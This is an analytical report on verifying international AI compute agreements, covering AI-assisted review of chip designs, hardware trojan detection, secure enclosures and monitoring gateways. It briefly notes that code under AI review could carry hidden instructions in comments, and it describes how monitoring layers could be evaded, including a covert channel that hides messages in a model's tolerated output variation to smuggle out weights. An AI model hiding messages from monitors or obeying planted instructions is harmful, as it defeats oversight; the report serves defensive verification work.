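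The most realistic tests so far of language models that read source code have involved finding flaws, which matter here because a state may disguise a backdoor as a mistake. Planted flaws are a poor test because a model may be able to find them without any reasoning about security. *AttackonCTF* (2026) used 50 planted flaws from three OpenTitan competitions, and according to MacDonald and colleagues, it shows that language models can find such flaws just by comparing the altered code with the original. Treaty reviewers could not do this with a rival's AI chip because they would have no clean original.

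MacDonald and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for unknown flaws in real designs. Several AI agents read the code, argue over each suspected flaw, and write a test to demonstrate it. In a $146 scan of about 23,500 lines of OpenTitan's hardware source code, the agents reported five flaws, and the project's maintainers confirmed all five as new. To estimate how much the agents miss, the researchers also ran them on an older version of Caliptra's firmware with 34 known flaws, which the maintainers had fixed only after the AI models' training data ended. The agents found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon, both Google models. Five scans of the same firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 25 distinct findings, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. Because results vary this much and scans are inexpensive, reviewers should scan a design many times with different models.

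These were accidental flaws, in projects whose maintainers wanted to find them. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains nothing meant to manipulate the AI, such as instructions hidden in comments. A state hiding a backdoor would consider such manipulation. Reviewers could delete the comments and rename every signal before a scan, but this would remove many of the clues to what the code is for.

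### A joint review under secrecy

Scher and Thiergart expect that the small group of experts reviewing the designs for each country might have to repeat their tests at several points in the design process. The experts would probably work in a guarded room, on computers with no network connection, and take out only an agreed report.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses a general trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness that demonstrates a state's compliance may also make it less safe. A full design is among a chip company's most valuable secrets, and experts who inspect it can remember what they saw. An expert who finds an accidental flaw in a rival's chip could report it, or could tell only an intelligence agency at home. The owner cannot repair flaws in the circuits of chips already in use, so this information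 could be very useful to an attacker. Reviewing designs before production would help, because the owner could still fix whatever the experts report. The owner could also run the same AI tools before the review, to leave fewer flaws to find.

The experts might disagree about what they had found. Some of the findings that MacDonald and colleagues collected went to more than one of Caliptra's own maintainers, who agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether a finding was a genuine security flaw. They disagreed mostly because one of them gave less weight to missing safeguards that an attacker could not exploit directly. Experts from rival governments would have more reason to differ than colleagues on a shared project, so an agreement should define in advance which findings block a design, and should let either side insist on removing logic that the owner can't explain.

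If the owner knows which detection programs the other side will use, its engineers can adjust a trojan until those programs miss it, much as TrojanGYM does. Each side should therefore bring its own programs and reveal them only after the owner has submitted a design that it can no longer change.

### Fixing the approved layout with a hash

A cryptographic hash, the kind of short fingerprint that a chip computes for its firmware during attestation, can hold the owner to that design. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two files with the same hash. After finishing their comparisons, the experts would compute the hash of the approved layout on each side's own computers and sign the result. Both governments could keep the hash or publish it without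 revealing anything useful about the design.

Years later, an inspector could compute the hash of the layout file at the foundry and compare it with the approved file's hash. A match would show that the foundry has the approved file, but a mismatch would show only that something has changed, not what or where. Someone therefore has to keep the approved file itself for comparison, perhaps in a vault that needs both sides' keys to open.

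The masks are harder to check because they do not match the layout exactly. Before making them, engineers add filler shapes and distort the pattern slightly so that it prints correctly. The resulting file has a different hash even when no one has tampered with it. Inspectors could record the hash after each step and repeat the steps on their own computers, but they would need the foundry's software and settings, which are also trade secrets. Or they could use a program to compare the two patterns, then examine any difference that the known adjustments do not explain.

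No one can hash a finished chip, so inspectors who photograph the circuits of a sample chip have to compare the pictures with the layout. The layout's hash proves that they are using the right one. The owner could make this less intrusive by dividing the layout into small tiles, hashing each tile, and then hashing the list of results. Inspectors could pick a tile at random, receive only that part of the layout, and confirm that it belongs to the approved design.

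Firmware is easier to compare, because the chip can report the hash of the version it has loaded, but it changes much more often. MacDonald and colleagues mention that their agents checked more than 800 proposed changes to three security projects in four months. A single approval of a chip's firmware would soon be out of date, and an agreement would need a quick procedure for urgent repairs.

### Would a clean design be enough?

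There is a reasonable case for reviewing chip designs before manufacture. In the NIST ranking, the danger falls most when the designer is honest, and one design review covers every chip of a model. But the ranking describes attackers who can choose where to tamper. Once reviews made it hard to hide a trojan in the design, a government with influence over a fab would tamper there instead. Perez and Pagliarini's experiment suggests that altering a finished layout at a fab would not take long.

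*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) treats trust in the design and trust that the manufacturer followed it as separate assumptions. Approving a layout doesn't show that the foundry will use it for every wafer. The foundry could use a second set of masks, or change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without altering the approved file or its hash. How much this matters depends on who controls the foundry. Buyers who trust TSMC but not the chip's designer get most of what they need from a design review. If the designer and the foundry answer to the same government, as Huawei and SMIC do, the review shows only that the government can submit a clean design file.

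Even a chip that matches its approved design can have a compromised device key. If the factory generates the keys and loads them into the chips, an employee can keep copies, and anyone with a copy can impersonate the chip. Bellemare's preferred remedy is a circuit that derives the key from tiny random differences between chips, which the manufacturer can neither predict nor control. Reviewers could confirm that a design includes such a circuit and that the key has no path out of the chip. Physical attacks on the circuit would remain a concern, and Bellemare cautions that the circuit's limits need more research.

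## Can finished chips be tested for hidden changes?

Inspectors can check whether a finished chip matches its approved layout by taking it apart, X-raying it or measuring it while it runs. Taking it apart gives the best evidence but ruins the chip, so they can only do it to a sample.

### Taking a chip apart

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware. For a finished chip, the work usually goes like this:

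1. Technicians open the package. They dissolve plastic with acid, or mill away the metal lid that covers some packages with several dies.
2. They often sacrifice one chip by cutting straight through it, to learn the material and thickness of each layer.
3. They remove the layers one at a time with chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions, and try to keep the surface flat.
4. A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer as a grid of small, overlapping tiles.
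5. Software joins the tiles into one picture per layer and lines the layers up.
6. Software picks out the transistors and wires, and works out the netlist from them.
7. Inspectors compare the result with the approved design. ASM International, a society of materials engineers, describes this step as a search for the root cause of every mismatch.

Inspectors who have the layout can save a lot of work by grinding the chip down from the back, photographing only the lowest layers, and checking that each standard cell matches the layout. A standard cell is a ready-made block that performs a simple logical operation, and designers build most of a digital chip from a library of a few hundred types. This method would miss a trojan that only reroutes wires in higher layers.

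Small accidents can spoil either procedure, because an uneven etch can permanently destroy part of a layer. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several copies of the same chip. Inspectors can use other chips from the batch if they all have the same trojan, but they have no other copies to check if only one chip has it.

### Four chips with planted changes

The main public benchmark for the shortcut dates from 2023, when Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues examined four chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. (These lengths are names for generations of chip technology, and a smaller number means denser circuits.) Moos had designed the chips, so the team also had the design files. The team couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, and his colleagues searched for the differences without knowing what or where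 they were.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that researchers examined more than 1.5 million cells and found 37 of 40 changes. The three they missed were all on a 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. About 500 unaltered cells set off false alarms.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in March 2026. The 2023 method mostly compared pictures of cells. The new one reduces each cell to the positions of its vias, tiny metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring above and show up as bright dots. To learn each cell type's normal pattern, the program lines up 50 examples and keeps the dots that appear in most of them, which filters out dust and noise. It then flags any cell that fits another type's pattern better than that of the type shown in the layout. Both methods were tested on the same 24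 changes in which one standard cell had replaced another.

| Process | Planted swaps | Missed, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Missed, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The new method missed none of the swaps, although bright flaws in the 65 nm images interfered with it badly. Checking the 28 nm chip took only about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of a person's time. But the test was easier than a real search would be, because Puschner's team had chosen the replacement cells more or less at random, whereas an attacker would choose cells that look like the originals.

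### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues therefore searched each chip's library for cells of the same width that do different things but have similar dots. They found very close pairs at all four nodes. The 28 nm library had five pairs with identical patterns, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each. At 65 nm, the closest pair scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of these pairs are a cell and its logical opposite, such as one that passes a signal unchanged and one that inverts it. In tests, the researchers' own method missed most swaps within the identical pairs. Their processor backdoor, which they never manufactured, used only swaps between lookalike cells.

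Better microscopes would only partly help. The average similarity between cells was 0.5 at 28 nm, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 at the older nodes, and the difference remained after the program filtered out most of the noise. Dorschel and colleagues think denser libraries are more regular and expect newer ones to be worse, but they are extrapolating from a single 28 nm library. Their images also show the chips only from the back. Some microscope techniques can reveal doping, the chemical treatment that determines how each part of the silicon conducts, and might tell some lookalikes apart, but they expect that doing this evenly across a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

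The attacker in the paper can only replace one cell with another from the same library, and cannot add circuitry, change the doping or use the masks in any unusual way. A foundry under government orders could do all three, and a change in doping can make a transistor behave differently without changing its shape.

If the chip's designer cooperates, they can counter the restricted attacker by telling the design software not to use any cell that has a lookalike. An attacker can still put such a cell into the layout, but it will no longer resemble the cell it replaces, so an inspector can spot it. For the 28 nm library, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which made the test design only 0.013 per cent larger, increased its power use by 0.022 per cent and worsened its timing by 0.047 per cent. An agreement could make this a condition for approving a layout, but it would not help with chips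 that already exist.

### Chips as dense as AI chips

Nvidia's H100 is made with a 5 nm-class process, several generations newer than any in these two studies. Karadağ and colleagues found that most published work on imaging chips concerns processes from 180 to 28 nm, which chipmakers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers deal with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that arrived around 2012, and none with the gate-all-around transistors that followed about ten years later. Nobody appears to have published a check of a whole chip at 5 nm or below. National security agencies and their contractors may be able to do more than they publish, since few others can afford the equipment, which costs millions of dollars. The published work is also hard to build on, because the 187 papers came with just 30 public sets of code, images or other material, and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce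 the main results with only seven of them.

Laboratories can strip newer chips, but doing so may destroy evidence. An article in the failure-analysis magazine EDFA (2025) describes work on a 10 nm chip, in which technicians grind the silicon to less than 5 micrometres thick and remove the rest with a reactive gas. The gas stops at the insulation between the transistors but etches away the transistors, so an inspector can still see where they were but can no longer examine their doping.

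The size of AI chips makes inspection harder still. Puschner's team inspected an area of about two square millimetres on one of their chips, according to Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations*. The picture of the 65 nm chip alone consists of 4,225 microscope images, according to CASA's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres. If 4,225 images cover two square millimetres, a single layer of an H100 would take about 1.7 million images at the same magnification. Capturing details a quarter as wide would take 16 times as many.

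False alarms would also multiply. Puschner's team had about one for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000, and checking each for one minute would take one person nearly three years of work. Better software would reduce this number, as the 2026 results at 28 nm suggest. But inspectors would have to examine the logic layers in the package's memory stacks as well as the processor.

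### X-raying a chip

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can in principle show every layer without removing any. The sharpest method, ptychography, uses no lens. A machine moves the sample through a narrow beam in tiny overlapping steps and records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. A computer then calculates what structure would produce all of these patterns. For the finest detail, the method needs the intense, orderly X-rays of a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator that only a few dozen laboratories in the world have.

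*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, a 2024 study of a commercial chip made with a 7 nm process, reports the best published resolution, 4 nanometres. That is fine enough to show individual wires in the densest layers. However, the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers cut it out of the chip with an ion beam, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The cutting made the chip unusable, although the X-rays did no serious damage.

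The scan was also slow for inspection, even though it captured 14,000 resolution elements a second, 170 times the earlier rate. If each element is a cube 4 nanometres wide, scanning one cubic micrometre would take about 19 minutes. A slice of an H100 one micrometre thick contains 814 million cubic micrometres, so scanning it would take about 29,000 years. A machine 10,000 times faster would still need nearly three years.

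A related method, laminography, works without cutting a piece out of the chip. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits with a record 4nm resolution* describes how the beam strikes a small region of a flat, rotating chip at a slant. In 2019 the same group used it on a 16 nm chip and reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. The magnification can be changed, so inspectors could scan a chip coarsely and then zoom in on a specific area, such as the block that holds the device key. According to the technology site HEXUS, the researchers expected scans to become 1,000 to 10,000 times faster within five or six years, and eventually to work on 2 nm chips. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, some of the same people (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) still wrote that such methods are too slow for large-scale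 inspection. They hope to speed up the scans by exploiting the regular, layered structure of chips.

Laboratories without a synchrotron get much coarser images. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) at NIST generated X-rays inside a modified electron microscope. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. This took ten hours, compared with about 240 hours previously, and they think two hours would have been enough. But 80 nanometres is wider than many of the features on an H100.

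Preparing the chips for these experiments also alters them so much that no data centre would want them back, even if the X-rays themselves do not damage the circuits. Fonseca and colleagues thinned their chip to six layers of circuitry and about 9 micrometres of silicon, then coated the back with platinum. *BeST* (2026) describes how researchers thinned a 40 nm microcontroller from the back before scanning it at the DESY synchrotron in Hamburg.

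### Measuring power and radiation

Electrical tests are fast enough to run on every chip. Detailed physical inspection takes days to weeks per device, so buyers reserve it for small samples, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026). Other chips get a quick functional test, which a dormant trojan will pass. The paper proposes an intermediate test that measures a chip's power consumption during a standard task, with any chip that shows an unusual pattern sent for closer inspection. The trial used microcontrollers, which are far simpler than AI chips.

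Power measurements can reveal even a dormant trojan, because its circuits may leak a little current or switch in time with the chip's clock. Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026), in *PATCH-FFT*, trained a program to find these signs in the power consumption of a small encryption circuit. It classified 89.6 per cent of the measurements correctly while the trojans were dormant. Its accuracy was 100 per cent for the easiest of the eight trojans and 77 per cent for the hardest, which only leaks some extra current.

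These numbers would probably be lower in a real inspection. All the measurements for a given trojan came from one 45 nm programmable chip, so they didn't include the natural differences between chips. When Senevirathne and Rezaei simulated such differences, accuracy fell to as little as 80 per cent. Repeating the measurement thousands of times would average out random noise, but not lasting differences between untampered chips. The program was also trained on labelled examples of the same trojan it was looking for, and an inspector wouldn't have such examples.

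Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, analyse the electromagnetic radiation from a running chip, without needing labelled examples or a clean reference chip. They tested this on small encryption circuits with four different trojans. They could distinguish a clean circuit from one whose trojan was active, but an inspector who doesn't know the trigger cannot count on activating the trojan.

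All of this would be harder with an AI chip. An H100 can draw 700 watts. If its 80 billion transistors shared that equally, a trojan with 1,000 transistors would draw about 9 millionths of a watt. A probe held close to one part of the chip would pick up less of the signal from the rest, but the trojan's share would still be tiny. Swapping one cell for a lookalike adds no circuitry. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine power tests as a supplement to physical inspection because the tests are inexpensive.

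Destructive and non-destructive tests work well together. ASM International describes measuring a chip thoroughly before taking it apart. If the chip proves clean, its measurements can serve as a reference for chips that stay whole. Inspectors could find a few altered chips in an otherwise clean batch this way. But if the whole batch contains a trojan and the microscope misses it, the comparison would miss it too, because the reference would come from a chip with the trojan.

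### How many chips to strip

Suppose a fraction *f* of a country's chips is altered and inspectors pick *n* of the country's chips at random. Each chip picked has a probability of 1 − *f* of being clean, so all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*), or roughly 3/*f* when *f* is small.

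| Share of chips altered | Chips to strip for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 |
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The total number of chips hardly affects how many inspectors need to strip, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. If a state has a million AI chips and has altered 100,000 of them for a forbidden training run, inspectors who strip 29 chips have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one. At a week per chip, that is about seven months' work for one laboratory. If the state needs only 1,000 altered chips, inspectors have to strip 2,995 for the same chance, which would take one laboratory nearly 58 years. At $30,000 a chip, they would also destroy about $90 million of hardware. A group of governments could afford this and set up more laboratories, but they would need a great many specialists.

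The table assumes that the test never misses a trojan. If dust and poor images hide half of the trojans at random, the detectable fraction of altered chips halves, and the sample needed when 1 per cent of chips are altered grows from 299 to 598. But a method that misses a trojan made of lookalike cells or altered doping in one chip will probably miss it in every chip, so a bigger sample won't help.

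Inspectors could save time by imaging only part of each chip. If every chip has the same trojan, they can cover the whole layout by imaging a different tenth of it on each of ten chips. If only 1 per cent of the chips have the trojan, imaging a random tenth of each one raises the necessary sample to 2,995, the same number as when 0.1 per cent have it and each sampled chip is imaged in full. It is probably better to examine the same critical blocks on every sampled chip and accept some risk of missing a trojan elsewhere.

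The sample must also be random. If the owner can guess which chips the inspectors will choose, or swap them afterwards, the sampling calculation is no longer valid. Inspectors therefore need a complete list of chips to draw from, and should seal the chosen ones on the spot.

No practical sample is large enough if the attacker needs just one altered chip. If one chip in a shipment of 100,000 has been altered, a random sample of 299 has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 chips. Harack and colleagues give the example of one altered chip that lets an outsider into a secured group of AI chips, where large amounts of unencrypted data are available. They conclude that inspecting finished chips cannot guard against such an attack.

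### Can anyone prove that two chips are identical?

Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, and no way to prove that two such chips are identical. A state could take apart dozens of chips, find no hidden changes, and still have no guarantee about the next one.

Resolution no longer seems to be the main obstacle to X-ray inspection, since X-rays can show the structure of a 7 nm chip in fine detail. But nobody has imaged more than a tiny piece of a chip at this level of detail, and scanning a whole chip would still take impractically long. Inspectors therefore cannot yet prove that a finished chip is unaltered. Faster scanning alone would not change that, because even a perfect image could miss a difference in doping between two chips with the same shapes and materials. Inspectors who want to deter a state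 from altering chips in bulk don't need proof, though, and can rely on the probability of detecting changes.

Secrecy could limit tests of finished chips before technology does. A cross-section reveals the material and thickness of each layer, and a full set of images reveals the design. Harack and colleagues expect companies and their governments to strongly resist any check on production that exposes such trade secrets.

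Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about older chips with larger features and fewer layers, which they think inspectors can image reliably. Dorschel and colleagues' results suggest some caution, since even the 90 nm library contained two cells with opposite functions that looked the same from the back. Designers can leave such cells out, so an older chip could still be a good choice if both sides plan for inspection from the start.

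## Could the system rely on simpler hardware that both sides can inspect?

No leading AI developer would want to train models on chips old enough for inspectors to image reliably. But the two sides may not have to trust the AI chip itself. If a simpler device controls or monitors it, inspectors can concentrate on that device, which does less and could perhaps be made on an older manufacturing process.

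### A secure processor inside a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-detecting enclosure with a secure processor, a combination it calls a flexHEG. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the secure processor, which checks the chip's work against a set of rules and signs a certificate with its device key. A certificate could confirm that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

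The secure processor could also block training runs above a limit, cap the number of chips working together, or encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can use them. Governments would change these rules through signed updates, and an update could require signatures from several of them. If the owner ignored an update, the AI chip's licence would run out, perhaps after three months, and the secure processor would disable the chip. Requiring several signatures would prevent one government from using this remote off-switch alone, but a flaw in the code that checks the signatures could let anyone who found it shut down a country's AI chips.

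The enclosure might have a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a battery-powered circuit then erases the device key. If an agreement only has to establish what chips did in the past, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering that inspectors can find later. If the agreement also covers future use, a state could break it openly, so the enclosure would have to destroy the AI chip on detecting tampering, for instance by discharging capacitors into it.

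Companies already sell enclosures like this for small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, count four products with the highest rating under the US standard, FIPS 140, and know of no publicly reported break of any of them. But they think a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and they can't estimate what this would cost per device. That cost matters a great deal to a state that needs 100,000 chips, unless opening one enclosure reveals a flaw that the state can exploit remotely in the rest.

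AI chips are also hard to seal. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without leaving a way in for a probe. The hardware also needs frequent repairs. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 H100s, stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have more than 50 interruptions a day. Operators could put spare chips in each enclosure, or open it under supervision, but someone could use any authorised opening to tamper with the hardware.

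The most secure option is to build the secure processor into new AI chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that it would take one to four years to get it into all the leading designs, and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped mattering for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start. For existing chips, they prefer replacing the network controller, the part that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. They think this could take two to four years if it proves straightforward, and cost $10 million to $100 million. But Nvidia now sells racks in which 72 chips exchange data over separate links, and that traffic would not pass through the network controller. The controller could read the AI chips' memory, though a sophisticated cheat might be able to feed it false readings.

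These estimates may be optimistic. The *flexHEGs memo* (2024) aimed for chips with such guarantees by the end of 2025. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe takes detailed power measurements from outside the AI chip, which is a long way from controlling what the chip runs.

The loss of performance depends mainly on how much data the secure processor encrypts. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the ordinary link to the rest of the server would take the equivalent of about 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power. The figure is 3 per cent for the fast links between chips and 11 per cent for all memory traffic. Dedicated circuits might reduce these losses. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would normally accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent, and up to 20 per cent with strong political support.

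The secure processor's workload also makes it harder to inspect. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip (the B200's generation), and to encrypt 800 gigabits a second. That would probably require a fairly modern manufacturing process, which would again make the circuitry dense and hard to image. A processor that only checked licences could be much simpler, but it would have little information about what the AI chip was doing. Either way, the parties would still have to trust the enclosure, the secure processor and its key, and whoever signs the updates.

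### Monitoring from outside the chip

Monitoring devices can instead sit outside the AI chip and leave it unmodified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two kinds, network taps and physical sensors, as part of a six-layer scheme. Each layer is meant to be able to verify an agreement on its own.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | Tamper with the chip or steal its device key |
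| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Disguise the data, or keep forbidden work where no tap can see it |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of the total work done | Keep the forbidden work within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Use a few loyal people and threaten the rest |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | Rehearse the answers |
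| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted messages | Keep the project small and secret |

With power meters, the owner of a data centre declares what work its chips have done. To confirm that the work is real, inspectors rerun random pieces of it on computers they trust. They then estimate how much electricity all the declared work should have used and compare this with the meter readings. If the estimate can be off by 5 per cent, a cluster of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. The paper therefore describes this kind of monitoring as most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much. Small amounts matter more as AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

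Network taps give more detail, but they are harder to install. Tapping every link between AI chips would require new versions of parts that manufacturers keep secret or package with the chip, while taps farther out capture only some of the traffic. Inspectors can't use encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the keys. Keeping the margin of error small could require a device for every AI chip, or millions in total.

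Even so, simpler hardware may be easier to secure than the AI chips themselves. The paper reports Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security features. Flaws in silicon usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors can be added to chips already in data centres, with little effect on their speed.

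One layer can catch a violation that another misses because the layers fail for different reasons. A backdoor that makes an AI chip sign false records does not change the reading on a power meter. A state could declare fictitious work to explain the electricity, but it would need engineers to invent that work, and one of them might reveal the deception. If three layers each miss a violation 30 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three will miss it 2.7 per cent of the time.

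In practice, some failures would be related. Taps and sensors might come from the same compromised factory, and neither can monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Whistleblowers and interviewers would both struggle to expose a small project run by loyal officers. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states could probably get around both the features inside AI chips and the devices outside them until much more research is done. The three layers that depend on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work here.

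### Building one monitor together, or two apart

A data centre's owner also has reason to fear the monitoring devices. A rival's network tap could copy model weights or sabotage the cluster, so both sides need some assurance about how the tap was made.

Both sides could design and manufacture the device together. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne suggest locking a fab's machines to the agreed design, so that a representative of an international body would have to authorise making anything else. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every secure processor, and the chips would be sent to different test sites at random so that a corrupt manufacturer could not rely on a complicit tester. They also suggest buying secure processors from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and following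 the majority result. The other two could then outvote a processor with a backdoor, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the AI chip.

Petrie and colleagues recommend that designers extend OpenTitan or Caliptra, the open security designs that MacDonald and colleagues scanned with AI agents. Both are much smaller than an AI chip, but the agents still found flaws that public reviewers had missed.

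Researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for checking nuclear weapons, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI. Cankaya recommends largely giving up on jointly trusted processors and having each side rely on its own.

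Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply this idea to a gateway for all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The gateway overwrites any parts of a data packet's header that could hide a message, using random numbers to which both sides contribute. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
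2. A processor that the inspectors trust computes hashes of the packets' contents. Only the hashes go to the inspectors.
3. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the owner a copy of the light carrying the hashes. The owner recomputes them, and would notice if the inspectors' processor had sent anything else.
4. The owner's equipment retransmits the hashes on a new schedule to remove any signal hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter lets the inspectors' processor confirm that the hashes are unchanged.
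5. The owner stores the original traffic. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the data behind them. The sampling calculation is the same as for taking chips apart, but these checks don't destroy any chips.

In Cankaya's wider system, the owner would supply this data to a sealed room inside the data centre. Computers from the owner, the inspectors and a third party would each rerun the work and check it against the rules, and a result would leave the room only if their outputs matched. A trojan in the owner's computer could not produce a false pass alone, because the inspectors' computer would have to make the same error. Each side therefore needs to trust only its own processors and a few parts that both can inspect and that contain no logic, such as splitters.

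Cankaya and colleagues identify the AI's own answers as the main leak. Rerunning a model can give slightly different results because chips round numbers in different orders, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies. An owner could choose among the tolerated answers to encode a secret message. They estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns would close this channel. Cankaya has demonstrated them in software for a small model, Qwen3 4B, but has not yet optimised the program for speed.

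The gateway also does not stop forbidden work inside the data centre. It makes the results hard to get out, but only if guards and sensors prevent anyone from carrying them out or sending them by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya assumes continuous physical monitoring, because seals alone are unlikely to stop a capable state.

No one has yet built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans packet headers at high speed, but it used a programmable switch, and Cankaya thinks a treaty would need something harder to tamper with. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing network taps and ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped. Cankaya wants the whole system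 to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Holding packets back would delay answers by perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds, which a chatbot's users would hardly notice. One reason to put the gateway at the edge of the data centre is that the same delay between chips would seriously disrupt training.

Cryptography might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove that a computation followed the rules without exposing the data to anyone else's hardware. But Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Processing them should take well under a second. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

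### Approved plants at home

A state that trusts only itself can have its chips made in approved domestic plants. The US Department of Defense has done this for two decades through its Trusted Foundry programme. Its rules require custom chips for important military systems to come from accredited suppliers. A participant at a National Academies meeting pointed out that the rules don't cover off-the-shelf parts, so they don't apply to Nvidia's GPUs.

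The programme first relied on IBM, which transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries in 2015. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) describes the service as an overlay on GlobalFoundries' commercial production that protects classified information from disclosure. The Pentagon can therefore have secret designs made without showing them to a foreign foundry or to uncleared staff. This is useful, but it does not prove that nobody altered the chips, because an accredited plant can still employ a spy and may receive a design that someone has already tampered with.

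The Pentagon accepts older technology to get this security. GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7 nm process in 2018, and its most advanced process is still in the 12 nm class, generations behind the one used for the H100. An AI chip made there would do much less computation with the same electricity. The Pentagon also had very few suppliers to choose from, because its orders are too small to keep an advanced fab in business.

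It therefore began to look for ways to use commercial foundries without fully trusting them. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) describes plans to replace the trusted-foundry model for advanced custom chips with "quantifiable assurance", in which officials analyse possible threats, choose protections and justify the remaining risks. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, the evidence would come from detailed data on each step of design and production, and the Pentagon was trying the approach on a chip for GPS receivers. The change has been slow, and the inspector general found that the department had missed a January 2021 deadline for setting supply-chain security standards. The old programme also continues. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* reports a third consecutive ten-year deal.

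None of this would reassure China. A plant that the US government has approved, with cleared staff and secret designs, is where a Chinese inspector would expect the US government to insert a backdoor. Americans would have the same doubts about a Chinese plant.

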